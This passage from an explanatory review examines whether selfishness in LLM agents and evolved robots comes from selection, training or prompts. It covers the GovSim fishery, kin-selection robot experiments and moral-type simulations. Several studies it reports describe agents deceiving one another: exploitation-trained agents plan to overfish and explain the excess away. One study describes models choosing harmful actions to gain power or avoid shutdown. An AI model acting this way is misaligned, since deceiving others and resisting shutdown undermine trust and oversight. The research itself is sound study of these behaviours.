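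The threat of running out of energy doesn't reliably lead to attacks, either. In *The Energy Society*, Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026) gave five small models an energy budget that shrank with every word they generated. Agents earned energy by answering exam questions and shut down at zero. In one version, agents could sabotage others using little energy. They rarely did, although those with the goal of maximizing their own energy sometimes gave the others self-serving advice. When the goal was to maximize the group's total energy, agents donated energy to revive others and sometimes shut themselves down by doing so. Both the game and the models differ from those in the Sugarscape study, so the comparison doesn't show which of them explains the different results. It does make it seem less likely that all models trained on human text share a general survival instinct.

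### Overfishing without reproduction

GovSim, the resource-sharing test, has no reproduction, so there is no selection among its agents. In the original version, from *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024), five agents with identical instructions share a lake holding 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, see what everyone caught, and then talk. The remaining fish double, up to the lake's limit of 100 tons. If each agent takes 10 tons, 50 are left and the lake is full again the next month. The fishery collapses if the stock falls below 5 tons, and a group succeeds if it lasts 12 months.

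Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models on the fishery and on two equivalent problems about pasture and pollution. The best model, GPT-4o, succeeded in 8 of 15 runs. Most models never succeeded, and many groups collapsed after a month.

Whether this overuse is selfish depends on the period the score covers, because taking more can raise an agent's catch for the month but lower its total for the year. Suppose one agent takes 20 tons in the first month while the other four take 10 each. That leaves 40 tons, which double to 80. If the group then holds the stock at 80, each agent can take 8 tons a month. Over the year, the greedy agent gets 20 + 11 × 8 = 108 tons, instead of the 120 it would have had by taking its share. The others get 98 each.

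*Cooperate or Collapse* attributes overharvesting mostly to poor reasoning about long-term effects. The best evidence comes from a change to the prompt called universalization. At each harvest, the prompt includes a warning that the stock will shrink if everyone takes more than a certain amount, and gives the amount. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishery experiments and found that with this change GPT-4o-mini's fishery survived all 12 months instead of collapsing in the first. The prompt combines a moral idea with arithmetic, and Silverio and colleagues, in *Reproducibility Study*, found that the arithmetic accounts for most of the effect. An agent that stops overfishing once it knows the sustainable catch probably wasn't overfishing out of greed.

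In Curvo and colleagues' default fishery, every GPT-4o-mini agent took exactly 20 tons in the first month, an equal fifth of the lake. This also suggests that the agents divided the fish evenly without accounting for the need to leave some to breed. One GPT-4o-mini agent, in a group with other models, later explained that it had hoped to get ahead, so greed may have played some part. After talking to four DeepSeek-V3 agents, GPT-4o-mini cut its catch to a sustainable level, and those groups lasted the full year.

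The wording of the prompt also mattered. Curvo and colleagues wrote a version with the same mathematics as the fishery, in which housemates must remove rubbish before it makes the house unlivable. Of the 11 models they tried in both versions, three lasted the year in every fishery run and eight in every rubbish run. Agents in the rubbish version sometimes proposed taking turns, which agents in the fishery never did. The researchers suggest that the models had learned from human writing how people share chores. If so, this cooperative habit came from training, and the story in the prompt determined whether the agents used it.

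Researchers have since made the game harder. Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, used larger groups and multiplied the remaining stock by a random number between 1 and 3 each round. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, kept five agents and steady doubling, but removed any agent that could not obtain 7 tons a month from its catch and savings. Both studies concentrate on leaders or laws. The runs without leaders or laws are the ones comparable with the original:

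| Version of the game | Runs per model | Groups that lasted to the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 original, three resources | 15 | GPT-4o 53%, Claude 3 Opus 47%, GPT-4-turbo 40%, GPT-3.5 0% |
| 2025 reproduction, fishery only | 3 to 5 | GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo and DeepSeek-V3 100%, GPT-4o-mini 0% |
| 2026, eight agents, random regrowth | 10 | GPT-4o 0% |
| 2026, 20 agents, random regrowth | 10 | GPT-4.1 0% |
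| 2026, five agents, 7 tons needed to survive | 5 | GPT-5.4 Mini 100%, GPT-5.4 Nano 80%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 60%, Claude Haiku 4.5 0% |

GPT-4o always preserved the lake in the 2025 reproduction but never did in the larger groups where the fish stock regrew randomly. A fixed level of greed would not explain this difference. Newer models aren't reliably better, since Claude Haiku 4.5 failed every time in a game where the fish stock doubled steadily, as in the original.

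A group's failure is also weak evidence of greed among its members. In Rehm's study, single agents took more than the whole group's sustainable catch in at most 1.08 per cent of harvests. Yet the combined catch of the Claude Haiku 4.5 groups was too high in every round, and they lasted 2.6 rounds on average. Five agents taking 15 tons each will ruin the lake without any of them standing out. The Mistral Large 3 groups never overfished and the lake always survived, but on average only 1.6 of the five agents survived, because the others couldn't meet their 7-ton requirement. Using group survival to measure selfishness would count those groups as failures too.

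*Draining the Energy Commons* proposes a better comparison, which sets the agents' use of the resource against two calculated paths, one for a planner acting for the whole group and one for users who look after only themselves. The second path depends on how much weight users give to the future. If agents take more than even far-sighted selfish users would, selfishness alone can't explain it, and impatience or arithmetic errors become more plausible causes.

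### What would establish a disposition

Once selection is ruled out, a disposition is only one of several possible causes of selfish behaviour. To show that a model is disposed to be selfish, a researcher needs to measure the founders' behaviour, vary the framing, and compare models that differ in a single training step.

It is best to measure founders before they can react to each other. GovSim's first catch is a good measure because agents choose it before they have talked or seen anyone else's catch. The measurement also needs enough trials. If a model attacks half the time, its estimated attack rate has a standard error of 20 percentage points with six trials and 5 with 100. But even a precise founder measurement reflects the model and the prompt together, and doesn't show how much each contributes.

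Researchers have to vary the prompt to find out whether selfish behaviour comes from the instructions, and prompts can have large effects. When Faulkner and colleagues gave GPT-4o leaders a competitive personality, the leaders took 34.7 units per round, compared with 4.9 for leaders given a group-minded one. The competitive figure is high partly because those leaders usually ruined the resource at once, while there was still plenty to take. In mixed groups that lasted longer, leaders with the same personality took about 11. Under the definition used here, a tendency that comes from instructions is still a disposition, but retraining the model would be the wrong remedy for it.

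Rehm found an even larger effect from adding one sentence. Agents voted on a law that would remove one of them from a lake too poor to feed all five. They accepted their own removal 34 per cent of the time with no added sentence, 91 per cent with a sentence about duty to the community, and 2.5 per cent with one about acting in their own interest. A disposition can vary with the setting, as when a person is generous to friends and stingy with strangers, but a claim about such a disposition has to name the conditions. If one sentence changes a score more than switching models does, it is misleading to call the behaviour a property of the model.

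Comparing models that differ in one training step helps isolate the effect of training. The closest thing to positive evidence comes from Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*. They trained copies of the model Qwen3-32B on sets of invented documents about how people use AI assistants. The sets described the same 1,625 scenarios, none of them about fishing, but gave the users different motives, such as helping others or exploiting them.

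The researchers then placed one agent trained on stories of either exploitation or helpfulness among four agents trained on neither in GovSim's fishery. All five had also been briefly trained to help them follow the simulation's response format. In the first month, agents trained on exploitation stories caught 23.3 tons on average, while those trained on helpfulness stories caught 10, the same as their neighbours. None of the 15 groups with an exploitation-trained agent lasted the year, compared with 14 of the 15 with a helpfulness-trained agent. In every run, the exploitation-trained agent's private notes contained a plan to mislead the others. One took 30 tons, agreed to a limit of 10, and then planned to catch 12 because such a small excess would be easy to explain away.

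This meets both the founder requirement and the training requirement, because the first catches came before any interaction and the two trained versions differed only in their documents. Comparing those two versions with each other is more reliable than comparing either with the untrained one, because the training also seems to have done some general damage. Only 6 of the 15 groups of five helpfulness agents lasted the year, while all five untrained groups did. None of the 15 groups of five exploitation agents lasted the year.

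The evidence on framing is more mixed. Kumar and colleagues also had the models play a trust game, in which a player sends some of its $10 to a partner, the amount triples, and the partner may send some back. After a partner had exploited others ten times, the exploitation model sent 8 cents if the partner was a person. When a random device with the same record decided how much came back, the model sent $7.19, more than the helpfulness model did. Another player still received whatever the device didn't return, so simple greed doesn't explain the difference. The training seems to have produced something more like distrust of people, which is ruinous in a fishery.

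The Sugarscape researchers locate the cause in pretraining, which differs from later fine-tuning. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. For some of the models, they made about 1 per cent of the pretraining text synthetic documents about AI systems that behave well or badly. They then gave the models scenarios with two possible actions, one of them harmful but useful for gaining power or avoiding shutdown. The model trained without the synthetic documents chose the harmful action 45 per cent of the time. Documents about well-behaved AI lowered this to 9 per cent, and documents about badly behaved AI raised it to 51 per cent.

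The fall to 9 per cent is strong evidence that pretraining text can shape a disposition. The fall also appeared on questions about situations the added documents didn't cover, and the gap persisted after all the models had the same further training in helpfulness and safety. The rise to 51 per cent is much weaker evidence, because guessing would give 50 per cent, there was no rise on the questions the documents didn't cover, and after the further training this model chose harmful actions less often than the ordinary one. These results also come from multiple-choice questions, which may not predict what an agent does when it is running out of energy next to a neighbour who has some.

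Neither training experiment varied how much text about human survival a model was trained on. Each of Tice and colleagues' models took about 20,000 hours of computing on high-end chips, so testing the Sugarscape explanation in pretraining would be expensive. As a cheaper first step, a researcher could use Kumar and colleagues' method to train copies of one model on matched stories in which starving people either share or fight, then run each copy through a hundred two-agent trials, with and without the sentence about a game. If the copies trained on fighting attacked more often under both framings, that would be good evidence that survival stories can produce the behaviour. To show that such stories produced it in GPT-4o, a researcher would still need to remove them from the training data of a comparable model.

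## Foraging robots evolved from random controllers

Training and instructions can't explain selfishness in robots whose controllers start out random. Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) evolved 500 populations of such robots in simulation for *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*. Some populations ended up sharing nearly all the food they collected, while others kept nearly all of it.

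### The robots and their task

Groups of eight small wheeled robots pushed eight food items around a square arena 50 centimetres wide. A robot collected an item by pushing it to within 4 centimetres of the one white wall. It then either kept the reward or split it equally among the other seven robots. The selfishness score is the fraction of collected items for which the robots kept the reward.

A small neural network controlled each robot. Its inputs came from four distance sensors and two sensors that detected wall colour. Two outputs set the wheel speeds, and a third determined whether the robot shared. The network had 33 connections, and each connection's strength was a gene with a value from 0 to 255. In the first generation all the genes were random, so the robots moved arbitrarily and shared about half of what they collected.

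Each population had 1,600 robots in 200 groups. After ten one-minute trials, the researchers added up what each robot had received from food items it kept and from items that others shared. A robot got no credit for food it gave away. The program then drew parents at random, with chances proportional to this score, so a robot with twice the score left about twice as many offspring. When a genome was copied, each of its 264 bits had a 0.5 per cent chance of flipping, or about 1.3 changes per offspring, and pairs of genomes occasionally swapped genes. This went on for 500 generations. Evolution on that scale would have been impossible with physical robots, but the team had earlier shown that controllers evolved in simulation behave similarly in real ones.

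The researchers varied only two things, the value of a shared item compared with a kept one, which set the cost-to-benefit ratio of sharing, and how closely related the robots in each group were. They controlled relatedness by cloning genomes. Eight copies of one genome gave a relatedness of 1, and eight genomes drawn at random from the population gave 0. With seven copies of one genome and one of another, a robot's groupmate is its clone three times out of four on average, so relatedness was about 0.75. Other mixtures gave roughly 0.5 and 0.25. Five levels of relatedness and five cost-to-benefit ratios made 25 treatments, each run with 20 separate populations.

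### Hamilton's rule

In 1964, W. D. Hamilton proposed that natural selection favours helping when *rb* > *c*, where *c* is the reproductive success that the helper gives up, *b* is what the recipients gain, and *r* is their relatedness to the helper. Relatedness is 0 if recipients are no more similar to the helper than anyone else in the population, and 1 if they are always its clones. Helping should therefore spread once *r* exceeds *c*/*b*.

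Suppose a kept item is worth 1 unit to its finder and a shared item is worth 4 units to the rest of the group, a ratio of 0.25. Every robot collects one item. Half the robots always share and half always keep, and offspring copy their parents exactly.

| Relatedness | Average payoff of a sharer | Average payoff of a keeper | Sharers in the next generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 40% |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 50% |
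| 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 60% |
| 0.75 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 70% |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 80% |

In random groups, every robot gets an average of 2 units from its neighbours, and keepers also keep the 1 unit they found. In groups of clones, sharers live only with other sharers and get 4 units each, while keepers have only the 1 unit they found. Relatedness therefore changes whether the benefits of sharing go to other sharers. It doesn't change the total amount of food, since the average robot gets 2.5 units in every row.

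The Price equation gives the same figures. Okasha and Martens (2016), in *The causal meaning of Hamilton's rule*, show that with exact inheritance the change in the fraction of helpers is (*rb* − *c*) times the variance of the trait, divided by average fitness. In this example the variance is 0.25 and average fitness is 2.5, so selection lowers the fraction of helpers by 0.1 when relatedness is 0 and raises it by 0.3 when relatedness is 1.

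### Where sharing gave way to selfishness

In the treatments with the lowest cost-to-benefit ratio, 0.01, a shared item was worth a hundred times as much to the group as a kept item was to its finder. Unrelated robots still evolved to keep almost everything, while robots with a relatedness of 0.25 or more evolved to share almost everything. At higher ratios, sharing evolved only among closer relatives. In every case, the switch from keeping to sharing occurred where relatedness exceeded the cost-to-benefit ratio.

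The levels of relatedness were about 0.25 apart, so most treatments test the rule's threshold only coarsely. Four treatments are a finer test, because relatedness equalled the ratio and neither behaviour should have had an advantage. Even a slight advantage could have added up over 500 generations. Average sharing in these treatments did not differ significantly from its starting value of 0.5. The populations drifted apart, though, with a standard deviation of roughly 23 percentage points. The variance between populations, adjusted for the average level of sharing, was more than ten times that in the other treatments.

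No population became completely selfish or completely generous, which Waibel and colleagues attribute to mutation. When nearly every robot keeps its food, random changes to the genes can hardly make the population more selfish, but they can make some robots share. Mutation then increases sharing (the transmission term), and selection reduces it again (the selection term). Consistent with this, populations ended up closer to the extremes when selection was stronger.

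### Why selection is the best explanation

A disposition in the founders can't explain the results, since all 25 treatments began with random genes and ended with very different behavior. The robots weren't responding to present circumstances either, because they had no memory and couldn't sense what an item was worth or who their relatives were. Changing the payoffs or the cloning therefore changed which robots reproduced without giving the robots anything new to react to.

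Random mutation worked the same way in every treatment and tended to pull populations away from both extremes, so mutation bias can't explain why some became selfish and others generous. Drift would have made populations in the same treatment diverge, as it did where relatedness equalled the ratio, but in the other treatments the 20 populations ended up close together.

Sharing might also have spread because it was linked to some other useful trait. To test for such links, the researchers made one random mutation in each of about 4,000 evolved robots. In one treatment, 140 of these mutations affected sharing, and 54 of the 140 also affected how much food the robot collected, so the two traits shared some genes. But good foraging was an advantage in all the treatments, and a link with foraging doesn't explain why sharing switched at a different level of relatedness whenever the payoffs changed.

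The program copied every genome from a known parent, so a researcher could calculate a selection term for each generation. Waibel and colleagues reported levels of sharing instead. Their evidence is arguably better than a covariance would have been, because they experimentally varied the conditions of selection and the outcome changed as predicted.

Okasha and Martens show how far a statistical estimate can be from the effect of an intervention. They imagine picking a selfish individual at random and switching it to helping. Suppose helping lowers the helper's payoff by 1, partners who both help get a bonus of 3 each, relatedness is 0.5 and 40 per cent of the population helps. By their formulas, a regression estimates that helping raises the helper's own payoff by 0.4, but the switch would lower the average selfish individual's payoff by 0.4, because only one in five selfish individuals has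 a partner who helps. The two figures agree when there is no such bonus. The robots' payoffs included no bonus of this kind, since a shared item was worth the same whatever the other robots did.

Waibel and colleagues also fixed the costs, benefits and relatedness before each run, so the rule could have failed. Allen (2025) points out in *Embracing the complexity of cooperation* that researchers often instead estimate *b* and *c* by regression after they know how the trait changed, in which case the rule predicts nothing new.

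Still, Hamilton's rule was likely to hold in this experiment, because the experimenters designed the robots' payoffs so that the effects on fitness were linear and independent. Van Veelen notes that people on both sides of the dispute over the rule agree that it works under those conditions. The main uncertainty was whether complicated genetics would make the prediction fail. The rule held even though many mutations had large effects and, in nearly 60 per cent of the robots tested, the effect of one mutation depended on another gene.

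The biologist Martin Nowak, a critic of Hamilton's rule, objected that the study doesn't show whether the rule predicts correctly in real biological systems, according to MIT Technology Review (2011). That is a fair objection to using the robots as evidence about animals, since nobody sets how much an animal's altruism harms it and helps others. But it doesn't weaken the case that selection made these robots selfish.

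### Similar results in other artificial populations

The same laboratory had already found a similar pattern with a different measure of selfishness. *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* (Floreano and Keller, 2010) describes groups of ten robots that could push small tokens alone or large tokens together. A small token earned 1 unit for the robot that pushed it, and a large one earned 1 unit for every robot in the group. Unrelated robots evolved to push the small tokens, while clones mostly pushed the large ones.

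A separate team, André and Nolfi (2016), obtained the same kind of result in *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*. They simulated pairs of robots that occasionally got stuck and could free each other, which took time away from foraging. The controllers again started out random. Helping stayed very low in ten runs with unrelated partners and rose in ten runs with clones. The unrelated robots helped even less often than they would have by accident. They freed a stuck partner more often when the researchers made it invisible, which means that they had evolved to avoid it.

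In these experiments, people chose the measure of success and a program used it to select the parents. Winfield (2024), in *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, therefore calls the method robot husbandry and says it models artificial selection, not natural selection. In the terms of the dispute over selfish AI, this is a breeder scenario. The breeders had complete control over reproduction, but many populations still became selfish because the score rewarded each robot for the food it received. Control over reproduction prevents selfishness only if the breeder's criterion doesn't reward it.

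A newer simulation comes closer to natural selection because no program ranked the agents, and any agent with enough energy could reproduce. Taylor-Davies, Hamon and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution*, let up to 2,500 agents with initially random neural networks live on a grid. Agents fed others more, and favoured their own offspring more, in environments where fed infants outlived unfed ones by a wider margin. That margin explained only about a quarter of the variation in (the logarithm of) feeding, a much looser relationship than in the robot experiment. The relationship weakened when the researchers placed newborns at random locations instead of next to their parents, as expected from Hamilton's rule.

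### What does not carry over to language-model agents

Unlike the robots, LLM agents can already share, steal and bargain in the first round, but selection can still change the dispositions they start with. André and Nolfi bred robots that always helped a stuck partner, filled ten populations with them, and let them evolve with unrelated partners. Selection quickly reduced the helping. Reversing selection in a population of LLM agents would similarly test whether their starting dispositions last.

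Changing the payoffs is also weaker evidence with agents that can read. If LLM agents read in a prompt that a shared item is now worth half as much, they may immediately share less, before any of them has reproduced. To change only selection, as Waibel and colleagues did, an experimenter has to change the rule for choosing parents and keep everything the agents see the same.

The copying step also matters, because a language model doesn't rewrite prompts at random. *Mutation Without Variation* (Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky, 2026) had language models alter small programs 300 times in a row, with no selection. In 87 per cent of these chains, more than 93 per cent of the changes led back to a program structure that had already appeared. A standard random mutation method showed no comparable convergence. Prompts may converge less, because they have far more room to vary than programs in the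 tiny language used in the study. If prompts do converge, selection will have fewer differences to act on, and the convergence could itself produce a mutation bias.

A language model can also produce behaviour that random mutation almost never reaches. In 2,000 generations, André and Nolfi's robots did not evolve reciprocity, which means helping partners who had helped them before. When the researchers kept adding reciprocating robots, reciprocity persisted in all 15 runs, so it could survive once it existed. But turning a selfish robot into a good reciprocator took at least 15 separate mutations, and the early ones made the robot worse at foraging. A language model could write "help those who have helped you" into a prompt in one step. The robots' failure to evolve reciprocity is therefore weak evidence that LLM agents would fail too.

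Relatedness in Hamilton's rule is relative to the population average, so weights that every agent has don't affect it. Running all the agents on one model therefore doesn't make them clones under the rule, and is no reason to expect them to evolve to help each other. If the agents differ only in their prompts and the experimenter groups them at random, their relatedness is about zero, as it was for the robots that kept nearly everything.

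## Selection among assigned moral types and attitudes

Agents that all run on one language model can still evolve if they have different prompts and pass them on. When a simulation copies the relevant part of the prompt word for word, heredity is exact, so copying adds no mutation bias. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025) built such a population for *An LLM-based Agent Simulation Approach to Study Moral Evolution*. A quarter of the founders had instructions to be selfish, so the experiment tests whether selection spreads or removes an existing disposition.

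### Four moral types in a hunter-gatherer society

The agents live in a text-based world, where they lose health over time and die at zero health or at age 20. Gathering plants is safe and restores a little health. Hunting yields more, but agents lose health when a hunt fails, and it takes about four hunters to kill prey reliably. Whoever strikes the last blow gets the whole reward and decides whether to share it. Agents can also talk, give health to others, rob them or fight them. A parent loses 10 health points when it reproduces, and a newborn starts with only 3, so the newborn usually needs someone to feed it.

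Selfish agents are prompted to live long and have as many offspring as possible, without helping them, and may lie, steal and fight. Kin-focused agents care for their relatives and may rob or kill anyone else. Reciprocal agents help those who help others in return, and universal agents help everyone and never rob or fight. Offspring inherit their parent's type unchanged. GPT-5 judged agents' types from their behaviour alone and was right about 89 per cent of the time, so the prompts produced distinct dispositions.

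Each run started with two agents of each type and lasted up to 80 steps. In the baseline setting, food was plentiful, agents could see each other's types, and they had two social rounds before each round of hunting, gathering and reproducing. The other settings halved the food, allowed only one social round, or hid the types. The table gives the number of runs in which each type was still present at the end:

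| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| One social round | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Hidden types | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 4 |

Several types could survive in the same run. In two runs, one with scarce food and one with a single social round, everyone died.

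The researchers conclude that every setting strongly disfavoured selfish agents, but the totals support this better than the results for individual settings do. Selfish agents survived as often as reciprocal ones in the baseline, and they outlasted the kin-focused type in the two settings where that type always died out.

Single runs of this simulation can be misleading. Zhou and colleagues originally reported that selfish agents take over when social interaction is costly, but in the 20 later runs, selfish agents survived in only one of the four with a single social round. The original runs used GPT-4.1-mini and the later ones used GPT-5-mini, so the difference could be due to the model or to chance. The project's web page, *Investigating Moral Evolution via LLM-based Agent Simulation* (2026), says that reciprocal agents die out when types are hidden, but they survived in two of the four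 runs with hidden types.

### Calculating selection on type

If each selfish agent scores 1 and every other agent scores 0, the average score in the Price equation is the selfish share of the population. Offspring always have their parent's score, so the transmission term is zero. *A Model for the Generation and Transmission of Variations in Evolution* (2013) notes that this is true of any error-free copying. Any change in the selfish share must therefore appear in the selection term.

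Suppose that eight agents leave ten descendants, counting parents that survive:

| Type | Parents | Descendants | Descendants per parent | Relative success, *w* | Share before | Share after | Selection term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 25% | 30% | +0.05 |
| Reciprocal | 2 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 25% | 20% | −0.05 |
| Kin-focused | 2 | 4 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 25% | 40% | +0.15 |
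| Selfish | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 25% | 10% | −0.15 |

The average parent leaves 1.25 descendants, so a selfish parent's relative success is 0.5/1.25 = 0.4. For the selfish score, E(*wz*) is (0.4 + 0.4)/8 = 0.10. Subtracting the original share of 0.25 gives −0.15, which equals the change in the selfish share from 25 to 10 per cent.

Zhou and colleagues report survival counts, curves of each type's share over time, and family trees, but no table of offspring counts by type. Because copying is exact, the share curves are enough to calculate the selection term. In the four runs with hidden types, for example, the selfish share fell from 25 per cent to zero, so the selection terms in each run add up to −0.25. Offspring counts would help explain this fall by showing whether selfish agents had few offspring or had many that starved.

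The covariance doesn't separate a real disadvantage from drift, which is a serious problem with only eight founders. The study has no neutral run, but its design allows a rough substitute because every type started with two agents. If type made no difference, all four types would have been equally likely to survive, and the selfish type would have had an average of 8.5 of the 34 survivals in the table, but it had four. Chance would produce four or fewer only about 1 to 3 per cent of the time, depending on which types survived together. This is fairly good evidence that selection worked against the selfish type overall, though four runs are too few to establish it for any one setting.

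The results for kin-focused agents are clearer. They survived in six of the eight baseline runs and in none of the eight with scarce food or a single social round. Chance would produce a difference this large less than 1 per cent of the time. Their generosity to offspring, which helped them in good conditions, seems to have caused them to die out in the harsher ones. In one of the runs with a single social round, for example, a parent reproduced, gave its newborn some of its remaining health and then starved, and the newborn died soon afterwards.

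### Why the selfish type did badly

The selfish prompt combines two traits, a willingness to harm others and a refusal to feed offspring. Newborns start with 3 health points, so neglect alone could have eliminated the selfish type. The kin-focused prompt also permits robbery and killing, yet the kin-focused type did best in the baseline. So the results don't show that selection works against harming others for one's own gain.

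The researchers combined the traits because a selfish agent that looked after its offspring would be hard to distinguish from a kin-focused one. But they could have separated the traits by adding a fifth type that neglects its young and never harms anyone. If that type died out as often as the selfish one, neglect would be the likely cause.

Selfish agents were also targets of attack. In one run with scarce food, a reciprocal agent proposed at step 1 that the others kill both selfish agents once they had built up their health. At step 2, one selfish agent attacked the other, which it considered a rival because it was the "same type, most dangerous." Both died by step 15 without reproducing. Visible type labels made such attacks easier, but they can't fully explain why selfish lineages died out, because when types were hidden, those lineages lasted about 30 steps longer but still died out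 in every run.

Founders made both plans, so selection can't explain them. Their prompts didn't tell them to form a death squad or attack their own type. GPT-5-mini came up with both plans from a short description of a character and its situation. So even when an experimenter assigns the disposition, some of the aggression comes from how the model interprets it.

### Changes in behaviour without changes in type

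An agent's type stays fixed while its behaviour responds to hunger, threats and neighbours. The transmission term can therefore be large for a behaviour even when it is zero for type.

In the invented population above, suppose selfish parents rob someone in 40 per cent of their turns and nobody else robs. Selfish agents are a quarter of the population, so the average robbery rate is 10 per cent. Food then runs short. In the next generation, selfish agents are only a tenth of the population but rob in 80 per cent of their turns, so the average is 8 per cent. The selection term is 0.1 × 0.4 − 0.10 = −0.06, and the transmission term is 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.4) = +0.04. Selection cut the selfish share by more than half, but robbery fell by only a fifth because the remaining selfish agents robbed twice as often.

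If food had become even scarcer, robbery could have risen while selection reduced the number of selfish agents. Someone with only the robbery figures might well conclude that the population was evolving to be more selfish.

Zhou and colleagues also ran populations with only one moral type, which could serve as a control for this effect. If robbery rises over time in an all-selfish population, selection among types can't be the reason. The paper charts how often agents in these runs took each action, but using the runs as a control would require the counts for each step.

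### Copying successful users

In the hunter-gatherer runs, every agent has the same model and only the instruction varies. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let both vary in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. They simulated 512 users, each with an AI assistant that inherits a base model (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and an attitude (Collective or Selfish).

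Before the games, each model wrote 512 strategies per attitude for each game, first in plain language and then as a computer program. The prompts for the Selfish attitude also used "opportunistic," "self-interested" and "individualistic," to avoid relying on one word. During the games, each assistant plays with a program drawn from the set for its model and attitude, and the model itself makes no choices.

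Each of the three games lasts 20 rounds. In the public goods game, a player keeps or contributes a unit, and contributions double before everyone shares them equally. In the collective risk game, everyone benefits if at least half the group contributes. In the common pool game, players draw heavily or lightly on a stock that regrows. Players are anonymous and can't communicate. They see only how many others cooperated in the previous round and, in the common pool game, how much of the stock is left.

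Each generation has four steps:

1. Users play four games each, in random groups of either 4 or 64.
2. Each user looks at one random peer and copies both the peer's model and attitude with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*βd*)). Here *d* is the peer's payoff minus the user's own, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *β* sets the strength of selection.
3. Each of the two parts has a 0.25 per cent chance of changing at random.
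4. Users whose model or attitude has changed draw a new program from the matching set.

With the standard *β* of 1, selection is gentle. A user copies a peer who earned 0.2 more 55 per cent of the time, and the peer would copy the user 45 per cent of the time. But small advantages can add up over the simulation's 2,000 generations.

Copying from peers can make it hard to say who is whose parent. *A generalized Price equation for fuzzy set-mappings* (2023) points out that someone can be both a cultural parent and a cultural offspring of the same person. Parentage is clear here because each user ends a generation with one combination of model and attitude, either its own or one copied from a single peer. A user's reproductive success is the number of users who got their combination from it, including itself if it kept its own.

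A user that copies a new combination of model and attitude draws a fresh program, so an unusually greedy program may earn a lot without its particular form of greed spreading. Selection across users therefore acts only on the model and the attitude.

### Separating the model from the instruction

The table shows shares of the population over the last 100 generations, averaged over 100 runs per condition. The first row shows the average expected if payoffs had no effect on copying, since random changes favour no attitude or model. Welfare is the group's total payoff on a scale from the worst possible (0) to the best (100).

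| Game and group size | Selfish | Claude | Gemini | GPT | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected without selection | 50% | 33% | 33% | 33% | |
| Public goods, 4 | 60% | 37% | 44% | 18% | 65 |
| Collective risk, 4 | 82% | 37% | 17% | 47% | 57 |
| Common pool, 4 | 44% | 8% | 84% | 8% | 91 |
| Public goods, 64 | 89% | 9% | 18% | 73% | 4 |
| Collective risk, 64 | 91% | 6% | 7% | 87% | 23 |
| Common pool, 64 | 81% | 47% | 19% | 35% | 15 |

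In groups of 64, the Selfish attitude took over in all three games and welfare collapsed. Willis and colleagues describe the neutral limit, in which the selection strength *β* approaches zero, but didn't run it. They did vary *β*, which is nearly as informative. In the public goods game at this group size, the Collective share fell from 23 per cent with *β* at 0.25 to 11 per cent at 1 and 4 per cent at 4. It also declined in the other two games. Strengthening selection made large groups more selfish, as expected if selection is the cause.

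At the end of these runs, selection and mutation were roughly in balance. When 89 per cent of users are Selfish, random mutation turns more Selfish users Collective than the reverse. This lowers the Selfish share by about 0.2 percentage points per generation, so selection must raise it by about the same amount. Under the copying rule, an average payoff advantage of only about 0.04 for Selfish users is enough to do that.

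The shares alone don't show whether the instruction or the model was responsible, because either can spread just by occurring often with the other. Suppose half of a population uses model A and half uses model B, and 80 per cent of A's users are Selfish but only 20 per cent of B's. If A's users have a relative success of 1.2 and B's 0.8, whatever their attitude, the Selfish share rises from 50 to 56 per cent. The selection term for the attitude is +0.06, although the attitude has no effect on success. It spreads because it is more common among users of the more successful model, much as deference to hints rose along with reward in the training experiment by Soubki and colleagues.

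Comparing attitudes within each model shows this. In the invented case, Selfish and Collective users of the same model do equally well. But in the public goods game with groups of 64, Selfish users ended up about eight times as common as Collective users for every model. The Selfish instruction itself therefore seems to have given its users an advantage. GPT also made up about 73 per cent of both the Selfish and the Collective users, so it had an advantage with either instruction.

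The common pool game with groups of four turned out differently. Gemini took over, but its users were almost evenly divided, with 43 per cent of the population Collective and 41 per cent Selfish. Among the few remaining Claude and GPT users, most were Collective. So selection mainly spread a model, and whether the Selfish instruction was a handicap depended on the model that received it. (These are averages over runs, so the two kinds of Gemini user may not have coexisted in the same run.)

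To compare the programs' behaviour, Willis and colleagues ran each one against every possible sequence of choices by three opponents over seven rounds. The same instruction produces different dispositions in different models. In the public goods game, Collective programs cooperated 68 per cent of the time if Claude wrote them, 67 per cent if GPT did and 39 per cent if Gemini did. Selfish programs cooperated 8, 9 and 14 per cent of the time, respectively.

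Combining these scores with the population shares separates the effects of the two inherited parts, the model and the attitude. Average cooperation on the public goods test would be 34 per cent if all six combinations were equally common, and it is 16 per cent with the final shares from groups of 64. It would also be 16 per cent if only the attitudes had changed and the models had stayed equally common. The fall in cooperation therefore came from the spread of an instructed attitude, and GPT's rise to 73 per cent of the population contributed almost nothing to it.

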